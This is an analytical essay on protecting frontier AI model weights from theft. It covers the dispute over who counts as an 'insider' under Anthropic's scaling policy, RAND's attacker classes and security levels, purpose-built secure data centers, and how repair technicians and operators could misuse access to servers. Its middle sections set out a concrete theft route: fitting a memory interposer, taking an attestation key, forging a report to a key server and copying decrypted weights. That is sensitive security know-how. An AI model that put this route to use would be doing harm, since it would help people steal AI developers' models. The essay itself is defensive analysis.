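The broad definition clears Anthropic of breaking its policy, but it makes the policy a much weaker promise than most readers would have understood. The narrow definition keeps the promise strong, which means Anthropic has to be able to stop a technician, or an executive without authorized access, who can get to a running server.

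Karnofsky agreed that the attackers Anthropic had promised to withstand included partners' employees with physical access but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the assessment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was highly protected. He estimated that hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, depending on whom Anthropic had authorized, still had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

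The two men's argument over a word became a factual disagreement about whether people who can open a server can extract the weights from it. Neither offered public evidence that would settle the question.

Karnofsky's argument about the purpose of the standard was stronger. For models as capable as those of late 2025, he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought that security against opportunistic thieves would deal with most of that threat. The changelog contains a similar argument. Anthropic describes the danger there as many people using a model without safeguards to help make weapons, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. An executive who steals Claude to improve a rival product adds little to this danger. Karnofsky acknowledged that the risk could grow with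 more capable models. Habryka called the priority reasonable, but wanted Anthropic to state openly that it wasn't trying to withstand its largest American competitors.

### The policy since version 3.0

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for the next version to clarify or revise the point. In version 2.2, Anthropic had also committed to trying to clarify any unintended ambiguity in the next update.

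The next update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite. The part that sets out thresholds and safeguards doesn't list attackers or define an insider. In it, Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" that it doesn't name. Whether a host's executives are covered therefore still depends on the ASL-3 standard, and there was already disagreement about whom that standard covered.

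Anthropic's new recommendations for the whole industry do cover insiders. Once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would require controls on "employees and contractors", including the chief executive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomed this as protection against insider threats. But it does little to settle whether hosts count as insiders, because the chief executive it refers to is the developer's own. A technician at a data center might count as a contractor, but the head of Amazon would not. Anthropic also says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

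In a less noticed passage on the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. Taken literally, this means developers should treat Amazon, Google and Microsoft as possible thieves until they join one, which is close to Habryka's position. Anthropic may not have been thinking of its hosts, and the recommendation applies only to AI systems at that level of capability.

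Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, still has the same wording on employees, contractors and companies within a safety regime. In its public summaries of the changes up to version 3.3, Anthropic discusses capability thresholds and external review, among other things, but doesn't mention partners' staff or the meaning of "insider".

Anthropic now gives details of its security in periodic Risk Reports. The February 2026 report has an appendix of about two pages on model weight security. Anthropic redacted the preceding appendix in full. The policy allows Anthropic to redact sensitive details about the organizations it works with, so even if it wrote a complete account of what it requires from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the public might never see it.

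## The case for purpose-built facilities against state attackers

Habryka was worried about a rival company's executives, but other planners assume that a foreign intelligence service wants the model weights. They doubt that any ordinary commercial data center could keep such a service out, so they want developers to put the most sensitive models in buildings designed to withstand an attack by a state.

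Most of them use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that is based on interviews with more than 30 experts. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, explains his pessimism in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He says that a computer system has millions of components, that its owner has never heard of most of them, and that a great many could compromise its security. He also points out that Iran's secret nuclear program and most American government agencies have suffered breaches.

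### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attacks by the people, time and money behind them. It calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
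| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | Up to $10 million | State powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, and access built up over decades |

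OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access. The leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Each security level matches one class. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attack. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most OC5 attacks.

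Even an amateur attacker (OC1) could afford the equipment for the 2025 interposer attacks, but would lack the skill to use it and a way into the building, both of which a state could obtain. RAND also warns that the cost of developing an attack does not reliably predict what states will do, because they reuse their tools.

### How RAND rates physical attacks

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, seven of which involve unauthorized physical access. Its experts scored the feasibility of each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for every attacker class. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attackers closer to the weights, even if they don't obtain them.

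The commentary on the seven physical attacks explains who could carry them out and how hard they would be:

| Attack | RAND's assessment |
|---|---|
| Reaching servers or other sensitive equipment directly | Often possible without exceptional security, by breaking in, impersonating someone or working as a cleaner or repairer |
| Leaving USB sticks or similar devices for staff to plug in | Fairly easy unless the company forbids or blocks unknown devices |
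| Reaching a company's devices elsewhere | Possible in homes and public places; states can also use airports and hotel rooms |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | Possible through flaws in their software, which researchers and activists have found repeatedly |
| Breaking into hardware built to resist tampering | Difficult; probably limited to large organizations that do it regularly, including skilled state agencies |
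| Armed break-in | Much more expensive and risky than quiet entry, and easier to trace |
| Military takeover | Limited to states and exceptionally large criminal groups; not too difficult for them, but likely to provoke retaliation |

Attackers have gained physical access to machines at banks and data centers several times. Attackers posing as janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a Japanese bank's London office. In 2007, robbers broke into a Chicago colocation building, incapacitated the guard and took servers, in the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country. None of these cases involved copying a model.

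The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, so their scores probably overstate an attacker's chances at a building guarded as heavily as Google describes. For attacks on a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the defense was in place.

The experts agreed much less about physical attacks than about hacking, and less about states than about weaker attackers. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The scores also predate the 2025 interposer attacks. RAND lists bribery, supplier tampering and access approved by an organization's own leaders under other headings, so the seven physical attacks leave out some of the easiest ways to reach a server.

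### What each level requires of a building

An ordinary commercial cloud data center meets RAND's physical requirements for SL2, which are guards, entry limited to authorized people, and a visitor log.

At SL3, anyone going from a public area to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. The developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, must provide the security. Guards check for intruders frequently, for example every hour, and search thoroughly for unauthorized devices about once a month. A monthly search could easily miss an interposer that an attacker installs and removes on the same day.

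SL3 also requires machines that the developer shares with no other company, on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND gives Amazon's GovCloud as an example and says standard AWS does not qualify. If Habryka is right that Claude runs in ordinary cloud data centers, those sites do not meet this requirement, although RAND accepts that a developer might achieve the same protection another way.

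SL4 adds more guards and electronic surveillance, a detailed log of all access and a ban on devices near the machines. The developer must also protect the machines against eavesdropping and against the simplest attacks that read secrets from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The limit on how fast data can leave must be enforced by hardware rather than software. For researchers who work directly with the weights, RAND suggests, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model would then take about 285 years. RAND recommends planning as if the model were at least ten times smaller, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful. A copy one-tenth the size would still take more than 28 years. Someone who carries out a drive or attaches their own equipment avoids the limit, so the limit works only if the building is also secure.

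SL4 also calls for TEEs to protect the weights while a model runs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. The 2025 attacks weaken this part of SL4. SL4 doesn't depend on TEEs alone, because RAND wants four independent layers of security. But a developer shouldn't count a TEE as one of the four if an interposer can defeat it.

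At SL5, someone supervises every person who enters, staff regularly inspect devices, and most of the hardware's communication functions are disabled. Except when a model is in use, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. The developer makes its own hardware or buys it from an extremely reliable source, and the number of independent layers rises to eight. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

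Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, which would make special buildings unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case special buildings would be little help against the strongest states. The case for building them therefore depends on the truth lying somewhere between these views, and there is little public evidence that it does.

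### What RAND has changed since 2024

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the research ideas behind AI models. It keeps the attacker classes and the definitions of the five levels. Its new expert ratings cover the theft of ideas, so the 2024 ratings remain the relevant ones for weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list nine physical attacks, including removing devices or storage and reading someone's screen over their shoulder. Their level 4 includes tamper protection for server racks, a requirement that two people be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive material, and searches of people leaving secure areas. They wrote these measures to protect ideas, but the same measures would make it harder for a technician to work on a server alone or leave with a drive.

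Their experts judged that OC1 and OC2 attackers would find it much harder to compromise hardware in the supply chain than software. Tampering with hardware takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a long presence near the target. States can arrange all three, so level 4 also calls for independent checks on the hardware supply chain.

### The secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests. The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separated partitions connected through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An attacker who gets data into a partition therefore can't use the same link to take anything out.

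Users still need the model's answers, so some data has to leave, and a diode that lets answers out would also let out pieces of the weights. The rules for what may cross between partitions therefore matter as much as the diodes, and RAND wants engineers to prove mathematically that the protocols follow their specification. It also wants each component to have only the features it needs, at every level of design from the overall concept to the circuits. The software is fixed, so an intruder has fewer opportunities to introduce code, and few people can reach the machines.

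A mathematical proof covers the design, but it can't show that the circuit board in the rack matches that design. The operator would still have to control deliveries and supervise repairs.

Isolated, purpose-built sites have also failed. According to a news report that RAND cites, the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program used front companies to get a mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant, where he allegedly plugged in a USB device. But a building that fails to stop sabotage like Stuxnet might still stop the theft of model weights, because a thief has to get a very large file out, while the saboteurs had to get a small program in.

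RAND now says that developers could build such a facility with proven technologies, though two years earlier it called SL5 impossible. The new design gives up much of the flexibility that a commercial service needs, which helps reconcile the two claims. RAND recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its confidence comes from the individual technologies rather than a working facility.

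### How far current data centers fall short

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concluded that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. This support for RAND's view is not fully independent, because Brass Gershovich also led RAND's work on research ideas.

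Hardware may be a neglected weakness. Attackers could tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. They could also infer encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and today's AI hardware probably has poor defenses against this. Chipmakers keep their designs secret, which makes the problem hard for outside researchers to study.

IAPS describes three ways attackers can get model weights out after breaking in: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels. It is more hopeful about defending against this stage of a theft. People can't memorize a terabyte of weights or pass it on in conversation, so weights are easier to defend than research ideas.

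The two authors expect companies to spend too little on security because other companies and the public bear part of the cost of a theft. They also say that security features are cheaper to include at the start than to add later, which makes the current building boom a good time to act. But they acknowledge that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

IAPS called for a security standard specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) also treated these sites as a distinct class that faces threats from states and sophisticated insiders. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, analyzes threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

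Developers publish little about which RAND level they have reached. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that, as of May 2025, most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below the rest. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. She knows many of the companies but gave no evidence for individual ones.

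### What developers would give up

Most customers couldn't use a model in a secure inference data center the way they use one now. Developers update their commercial models often, connect them to the web and other software, and serve them from many locations. One of the open questions Thiergart listed is whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and it recommends the facilities only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This limited scope answers the objection to the design itself, because a military user may accept an older model and slower repairs for better protection.

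Staffing is another problem. Thiergart says that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its engineers are not American citizens, and that few would move to a remote site. She also thinks that dividing information as strictly as government programs do would reduce productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works and perhaps to require government help and years of preparation. But they expect protecting ideas to interfere with productivity more than protecting weights would. A building that only runs finished models needs few researchers, so it should avoid many of these problems.

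A more serious limitation is that a state could steal the same model from an ordinary cloud if the developer also sells it there. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways around a security system. The secure site would still protect the government's own requests and make its copy of the model harder to tamper with. To protect the weights, the developer would have to keep the model out of ordinary data centers and give up most of its sales revenue.

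## What a memory interposer gives a thief of model weights

Goodin wrote in a news report on TEE.fail, which Schneier quotes, that after this attack the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia "can no longer be trusted". That doesn't settle whether an attacker can get an AI developer's weights, the same question on which Habryka and Karnofsky ended their argument. The researchers recovered cryptographic keys and, with Battering RAM, the contents of protected main memory. But a model in use keeps its weights mainly in a different kind of memory, which an interposer can't reach. The more realistic danger is that a thief uses a stolen key to make the developer's own systems release the weights.

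### Where the weights sit while a model runs

An AI server contains ordinary processors and AI chips, usually Nvidia GPUs. The processors run the operating system and send commands to the GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic. The GPUs read the weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that the manufacturer builds into the same package as the GPU. Unlike the processors' memory, which plugs into DIMM slots, HBM has no slot where someone could insert a device.

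A few GPUs can hold a whole model. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so four of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and a rack of 72 can hold 20 copies. In practice, a developer needs more GPUs per copy, because they also store data about the conversations they are processing.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes the contents of HBM, the memory inside the GPU package, as unencrypted on Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's two generations before Rubin. Nvidia considers memory inside the package safe from tools such as interposers. To read it directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing by IBM and Ohio State University, calls this technically challenging,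 with a high chance of permanently damaging the chip, and leaves it out of its analysis. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its confidential computing is meant to stop.

The weights in HBM are protected by the difficulty of getting at them, not by encryption. That is probably enough against a technician with a few minutes and a screwdriver. It is weaker protection against a state laboratory, or a company that can afford to ruin several chips while it practices.

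Other physical routes to data in use include a chip's electromagnetic emissions, its power consumption and the links between chips.

### What current systems encrypt

Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) from the processor to the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that all data passing between the GPU and the processor is encrypted. The treatment of the processor's attached memory and of traffic between GPUs depends on the hardware generation.

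| Nvidia system | Processor memory | TEE on the processor | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with Intel or AMD processors | DIMMs | Yes | Unencrypted in eight-GPU servers |
| Blackwell with Intel or AMD processors | DIMMs | Yes | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| Blackwell with Nvidia's Grace processor | Low-power memory, usually soldered to the board | No | No TEE that covers the whole system |
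| Rubin with Nvidia's Vera processor | Low-power memory on removable modules | Yes | Encrypted across the rack |

The unencrypted links on Hopper are a smaller gap than they may seem, because GPUs that share a model mostly send each other partial results while the weights stay in place. Partial results can still be sensitive, since they derive from customers' data. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier work that reconstructed neural networks from unencrypted traffic on memory connections and on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its GPUs.

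Nvidia lists confidential computing as unavailable on its Grace processors and supported on Vera. An interposer built for a DIMM slot can't be installed in a Grace system, but a thief wouldn't need it to get past a TEE, because Grace doesn't have a TEE. On a server without confidential computing, the hypervisor has full access to main memory and GPU memory. Whoever controls the hypervisor can copy the weights without opening the server, unless the cloud company has removed that access in some other way, as AWS says it has with Nitro.

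The same is true of any server on which the developer has left the feature off, and developers have a reason to do so because it can slow their models. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside TEEs. On Blackwell, they found that confidential computing lengthened the wait between successive pieces of a model's answer by about 1 percent with well-adapted software. With unadapted software, the increase was about 30 percent on a busy server and more than 100 percent on a lightly used one. Training slowed by 18 to 32 percent. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a loss of only 1 to 7.5 percent in output per GPU, for a single model with software Nvidia had helped to optimize. The two sets of results are compatible, but a developer would have to adapt its software to get the better one.

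On Rubin, the link between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted, and the TEE covers all 72 GPUs in a rack. Nvidia lists protections for these links and for attached devices, but not for the HBM. Vera's memory modules are removable, which makes repairs easier but could also let an attacker insert an interposer. Attackers would need a new device, since these modules don't fit DIMM slots. The device would help them only if Vera's memory encryption, like Intel's and AMD's, always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext.

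Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses heavily, also have HBM inside the package, so a device in a DIMM slot can't capture the weights held there. But Nvidia's link encryption doesn't apply to these chips. A developer that rents them has to ask Google or Amazon whether they encrypt the traffic between chips, and what stops their own engineers from reading the memory.

### What passes through main memory

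The weights pass through the processor's main memory at least once, when a server starts a model and loads the file from storage into main memory and from there into the GPUs. Verma and Drean measured about 15 gigabytes a second for an ordinary transfer to a Blackwell GPU with confidential computing on. At that rate a terabyte takes a little over a minute, though software may leave a copy in main memory for longer. Rubin could make it more common for weights to be in main memory, because its applications can treat main memory and the HBM as one pool.

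An interposer would see the weights encrypted in two ways during loading. The processor encrypts the private memory of the protected virtual machine. Software in that virtual machine then encrypts the data with a separate key and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, where the GPU reads it.

Nvidia's design for the second kind of encryption avoids the weakness that the 2025 attacks exploited. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it would be unacceptable for the same message to produce the same ciphertext each time, because an observer could learn from the repetition, so Nvidia's software mixes in a number that changes with every message. Nvidia's stated goals also included preventing interposers on the processor's memory from leaking data or code. But it leaves the encryption of the virtual machine's private memory to Intel and AMD, whose systems do produce repeated ciphertext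 and who don't promise to stop an interposer. Nvidia published that version of its goals in August 2025, about two months before TEE.fail.

Even so, a recording of the weights on their way through private memory would probably be of little use. The attacker's dictionary pairs ciphertexts with known plaintexts, and Intel (2025) describes the method as one for low-entropy data, meaning data that can take few different values. TEE.fail had to tell apart the entries of a small table. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so one block holds 16 weights of one byte each, and the number of possible blocks is

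256^16 = 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38.

Some weight values are more common than others. But even if each weight had only 16 likely values, a block of 16 weights would still have 16^16 = 2^64 likely contents, or about 18 billion billion. The attacker would also need a separate dictionary for every address, because the same block produces a different ciphertext at a different address.

Battering RAM can read protected memory without a dictionary, but it worked only on DDR4. An attack that did the same on DDR5 would change this assessment, since it could expose the weights during loading.

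### From an attestation key to the weights

The indirect route starts from how a careful developer would use confidential computing. The developer stores the weights encrypted on the operator's disks and keeps the decryption key on its own key server. When a machine starts up, it sends the key server an attestation. Nvidia describes a service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's. Once the virtual machine has passed, the developer can send it secrets such as model decryption keys. The check typically happens once, at startup.

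A thief with an interposer can exploit this procedure. On Intel's processors, the attestation key sits in main memory, where TEE.fail can extract it. The thief uses that key to sign a report that describes an unprotected machine as a protected one running the developer's approved software. If the key server accepts the report, it sends the decryption key to a machine whose memory the thief can read. The thief then decrypts the weights there without having to attack the HBM.

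The GPU's own report is harder to forge. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and says the key is never exposed to software or to the host. But if the verifier doesn't check that both reports come from the same computer, the thief can use a genuine report from a GPU in another machine, as Chuang and colleagues did. The underlying problem, Rezabek and colleagues explain, is that an attestation certifies which code is running but gives no evidence of where. An operator could move a workload to hardware in an uncontrolled place, and the customer would have no cryptographic way to notice.

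Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain. They did not try it against an AI developer's key server, and a frontier developer may well have stricter checks than the applications they attacked. The remaining step requires a key server that treats a valid signature as sufficient, but no further advance in hardware hacking.

AMD's processors don't expose their attestation key in main memory, so the thief would have to look for secrets inside the protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that this virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and has full rights to configure the GPU. If an attacker compromises it, the GPU's protection fails as well. The model's decryption key also passes through the virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues' attack on AMD leaked signing keys, but they didn't test whether it would leak a model's decryption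 key. That depends on the software that uses the key.

### What the thief needs besides the device

Someone first has to switch the server off and open it to fit the interposer. The developer will see the machine go offline and come back, but may not suspect tampering, because servers often fail and restart.

The difficulty of finding such a moment depends on which servers the thief can use. Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to the processor it came from. A developer that doesn't check which processor that is would accept a key from a server that the thief bought and opened at home. If the developer releases weights only to machines it already knows, the thief has to open one of those inside the host's building. Attestation keys also change when a processor gets a security update, according to Sakurai, so a stolen key may soon be out of date if the developer requires the latest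 update.

The second requirement is control of the host's privileged software, meaning the operating system kernel or the hypervisor underneath the protected virtual machine. TEE.fail used a modified kernel to put the right data where the interposer could record it. Without that control, a thief could record ciphertext but would have no reliable way to tell what any of it was.

The theft also works only if the developer releases keys based on the attestation alone. The developer has the most influence over this condition, since it doesn't control who opens the server or administers the host.

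Finally, the thief needs the encrypted weights, because the decryption key is useless without them. The operator already has the file on its disks, but an outsider with a forged attestation would have to steal it or get the developer's systems to send it to an unfamiliar machine.

### A technician, an administrator and an operator

A technician who replaces memory modules has the best opportunity to install an interposer, but usually has no administrator access to the machine's software. The technician would therefore need an accomplice among the administrators or a separate way to break into the machine.

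This division is weaker in some places than in others. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard that lets staff restart, update and repair a server remotely. Technicians can use it to "obtain full system access to everything in the node". Nvidia's GPUs block this path to customers' data when confidential computing is on, but TEE.fail requires control of the processor's software, not the GPU's. If a hosting company gives its repair staff the passwords to these controllers, a single technician could come close to meeting both conditions. A developer could reasonably ask a prospective host who holds those passwords.

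An operator that runs the servers already has both kinds of access. It can schedule the repair, change the host's software and copy the encrypted file, and its network carries the messages between the key server and the machine. It could extract a key from a machine the developer has approved, so a list of approved machines would not stop it.

The landlord of a leased hall or a colocation building doesn't have both physical access and control of the host's software, because its tenants administer the machines. It would have to take over that software before it could use TEE.fail.

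### Moving a terabyte

IAPS counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. One trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second needs

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes 13 minutes. A developer that watches outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing either transfer, and one that caps the traffic tightly can make the theft take years.

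A thief on site can carry the weights out on a drive instead of sending them over the network, so limits on network traffic won't slow the thief down. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a fast one can be filled in minutes. The thief still has to get the weights in readable form first, or get the encrypted file and its key.

The attestation route weakens the defense further, because the thief may only have to get the key past the developer's limits. A typical decryption key is 32 bytes, which would pass in about 0.3 seconds even at the 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggests for researchers who work with the weights. The operator can copy the much larger encrypted file from its own disks, over a part of the network that the developer may not monitor.

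## Technicians, contractors and executives with access to running servers

Fitting a memory interposer requires opening the server, which is normally done by repair technicians. A site with 100,000 AI chips probably needs them to work on 10 to 30 machines a day. The operator usually takes a machine out of service before the repair, so no customer is using it at the time. But a technician could leave a device inside that operates once the machine is back in service, and the chance of a colleague noticing depends on how strictly the operator supervises repairs.

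### What happens when a server breaks

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. Monitoring software takes a machine offline when it detects a possible fault, and stress tests then run for many hours. Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, including the memory modules (DIMMs). A diagnostic program identifies the part most likely to be faulty and gives the technician instructions, which may be to reseat the part (take it out and put it back) or replace it. The machine then repeats the tests. If it keeps failing, expert technicians diagnose it by hand.

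Google has about 264,000 such repair histories for six types of AI hardware, although some probably ended with a software fix. So technicians routinely open servers and handle memory modules.

The diagnostic program could also serve as a security control. It records which part the technician should touch, so someone who handles the memory of a server with a broken fan is departing from the instructions. But Google built the program to save time, and Wen and colleagues mention that repair records sometimes list the wrong action, so a mismatch between those records and the instructions would be weak evidence of tampering. The program covers only about 94 percent of cases on servers with Nvidia's H100 chips and 83 percent on a newer Google chip. In the remaining cases, people decide for themselves which parts to handle.

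The customer's software is normally no longer on a server by the time anyone opens it. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system on Microsoft's Azure cloud that automatically reports broken machines to Azure. Azure then takes the machine out of service and starts the repair, and the customer's virtual machine moves to a healthy server. Any model weights in the chips' memory are lost when the power goes off, so a technician who wanted them would have to plant something in the machine and wait for a developer to load a model on it again.

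Operators test a repaired machine before they return it to service. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster where this test takes 2 to 2.5 hours and puts the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them under heavy load. Such tests are meant to find slow or unreliable hardware. They might catch a crude interposer that disturbs the memory, but somebody has to look inside the machine to find one that works properly.

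### How often technicians need to visit

The best-known failure figures come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 would have

419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 47 interruptions a day.

Newer figures are of the same order of magnitude. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, which is too small a sample to tell whether newer chips are less reliable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to make many of the repairs.

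| Source | What it counts | Daily rate at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Unexpected interruptions of training | 47 |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | Interruptions of training | 29, with eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup | Recorded failures | 61 |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures | 8 to 21, if the rate is per server and each has eight GPUs |

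Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated a higher rate, one failure every 15 to 18 minutes (80 to 96 a day) in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

Many interruptions don't require anyone to visit the server. Meta attributed 78 percent of the interruptions in both of its papers to hardware, and software bugs caused many of the others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.3 percent of incidents over three months at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, occurred because engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. The team also investigated 92 incidents whose symptoms could have come from either hardware or software, and traced 47 to mistakes in users' code.

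Even a real hardware fault may clear without a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites measurements in which restarting training on the same machines was enough for 22.7 percent of failures at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The other failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and software can do the reset. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures produced an Nvidia error code, and the standard first response to each of those codes is a restart or a reset. According to Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), who present a simulator of cluster failures in *AIReSim*, most broken servers go through automated repair, and a person usually gets involved only if that fails.

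Applying the two shares in *Leto* to Meta's two rates gives between 8 (29 × 0.27) and 36 (47 × 0.77) failures a day that need a reset, repair or replacement. IBM's figure is within that range. Resets lower the number of visits, while upgrades and faults that don't stop a job raise it, so 10 to 30 visits a day is a reasonable guess for 100,000 GPUs. Meta also wrote that the Llama 3 training run needed significant manual intervention only three times. That probably refers to keeping the job running and excludes technicians replacing broken parts afterwards.

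Housing 100,000 GPUs at eight per server takes 12,500 servers. With 20 visits a day, a technician would open any particular server about once in 625 days. An attacker may therefore wait a long time for access to one specific machine, but gets a chance every shift if any machine in the building will do. Some servers also get more visits than others. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. Pattabiraman and colleagues also note that servers sometimes return from repair with the fault still there, so repeated work on the same server would not look strange.

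Memory repairs are much rarer. Only 2 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run came from the servers' main memory, a rate that would mean one every four or five days with 100,000 GPUs. An operator could easily have a second person watch each of those repairs. But a technician who replaces a different part of the same server may be just as close to the memory slots, so the operator would have to check the memory after other repairs too.

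### How many people have access

National statistics give little indication of how many people work near AI servers. The Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 data center workers in the United States in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, claims more than a million, presumably using a broader definition. Reliable figures are hard to find for a single AI site, or for the share of its workers who are contractors.

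The repair rate gives a rough idea of how many technicians a site needs. Suppose that 100,000 GPUs require 20 visits a day and that one technician completes four in a shift. That makes 35 shifts a week, which seven full-time people could cover, or about ten allowing for holidays and sick leave. Even if the true workload is three times as large, the site needs only a few dozen people to open servers. Many more workers lay cables, maintain the cooling or guard the doors, and the operator may let some of them into the server halls for convenience.

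A popular model runs at many sites. If 30 data centers each had ten technicians, that would be 300 people, which fits Habryka's estimate that hundreds of people outside Anthropic may have had the opportunity and a motive to take its weights. Most of those technicians would still lack the administrator access that the TEE.fail attack requires.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that servers in shared data centers are "swapped constantly", often by short-term local contractors. Shah worked on national security at the US Commerce Department, so she may well know this from experience, but the article gives no figures. It is also about colocation, so it may not apply as much to a large cloud company, which may need fewer contractors if it has its own repair staff.

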